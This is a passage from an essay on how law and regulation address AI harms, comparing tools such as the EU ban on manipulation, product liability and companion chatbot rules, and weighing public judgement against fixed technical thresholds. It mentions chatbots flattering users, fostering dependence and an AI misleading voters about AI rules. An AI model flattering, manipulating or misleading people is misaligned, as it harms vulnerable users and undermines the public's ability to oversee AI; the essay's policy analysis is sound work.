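| Tool | Who has to show what | Does anyone have to quantify the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| EU ban on manipulation | An authority: a banned technique, and a plausible link to significant harm | No, the authority judges each case |
| Risk assessments and audits | The company: that it looked for the risk and responded | Sometimes, often on a scale the company chooses |
| EU product liability | The injured person: a defect, damage and a causal link, with some presumptions | Yes, as an amount of compensation |
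| US state consumer suits | The state: misleading statements or unfair conduct | Not to show deception, but usually for damages |
| Companion chatbot rules | A regulator or user: that the operator skipped a required step | No, though California's private claims need an injury |
| Competition law | An authority or customer: usually an agreement or abuse of market power | Often, at least roughly |
| Taxes and general income support | Nobody has to prove that AI caused a particular loss | No, but legislators have to choose rates |

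Critics of relying on law can point out that most of these tools act after the harm. Bowen Wan's parents sued in October 2026, more than eight months after OpenAI had withdrawn the model she used. Legal protection also depends on where people live, what kind of loss they suffer and whether a lawyer will take their case. A robot arm's shield, by contrast, checks every movement before the arm makes it and protects every worker whose body fits the assumptions used to design it.

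Companies sometimes change a product before a lawsuit is decided. Character.AI stopped open-ended chats with minors after families had sued but before any verdict, and companies may act just because they expect a claim. But this pressure is strongest where a harm is visible and someone can sue over it, and it is weak for harms such as a small distortion of many people's beliefs.

Defenders of public judgement reply that people would still dispute these harms under a fixed threshold. The same flattering message might amuse one adult and endanger another who is delusional. The EU's criteria let an authority consider that difference, and a court has to give reasons that the losing side can challenge. A specification that limited flattering words per conversation would treat both people alike, and those who wrote it might never have to justify doing so.

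This is a good reason to leave the final decision about such harms to public bodies. It does much less to justify the delays, many of which have little to do with disagreement over values. New York's employers could have published their audits, and legislators could require chatbot companies to share data with researchers long before anyone agrees how much dependence is too much. Public judgement can also lead to a fixed threshold, such as a speed limit, which can be changed later.

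The reply also assumes that the public can judge, but an AI system that misleads voters may affect how they vote on the rules for AI. Physical injuries differ in this respect, since a robot that bruises a worker doesn't impair the judgment of the people who set its force limit. Rules on researchers' access to data are therefore especially important for epistemic harm, which its victims may not notice.
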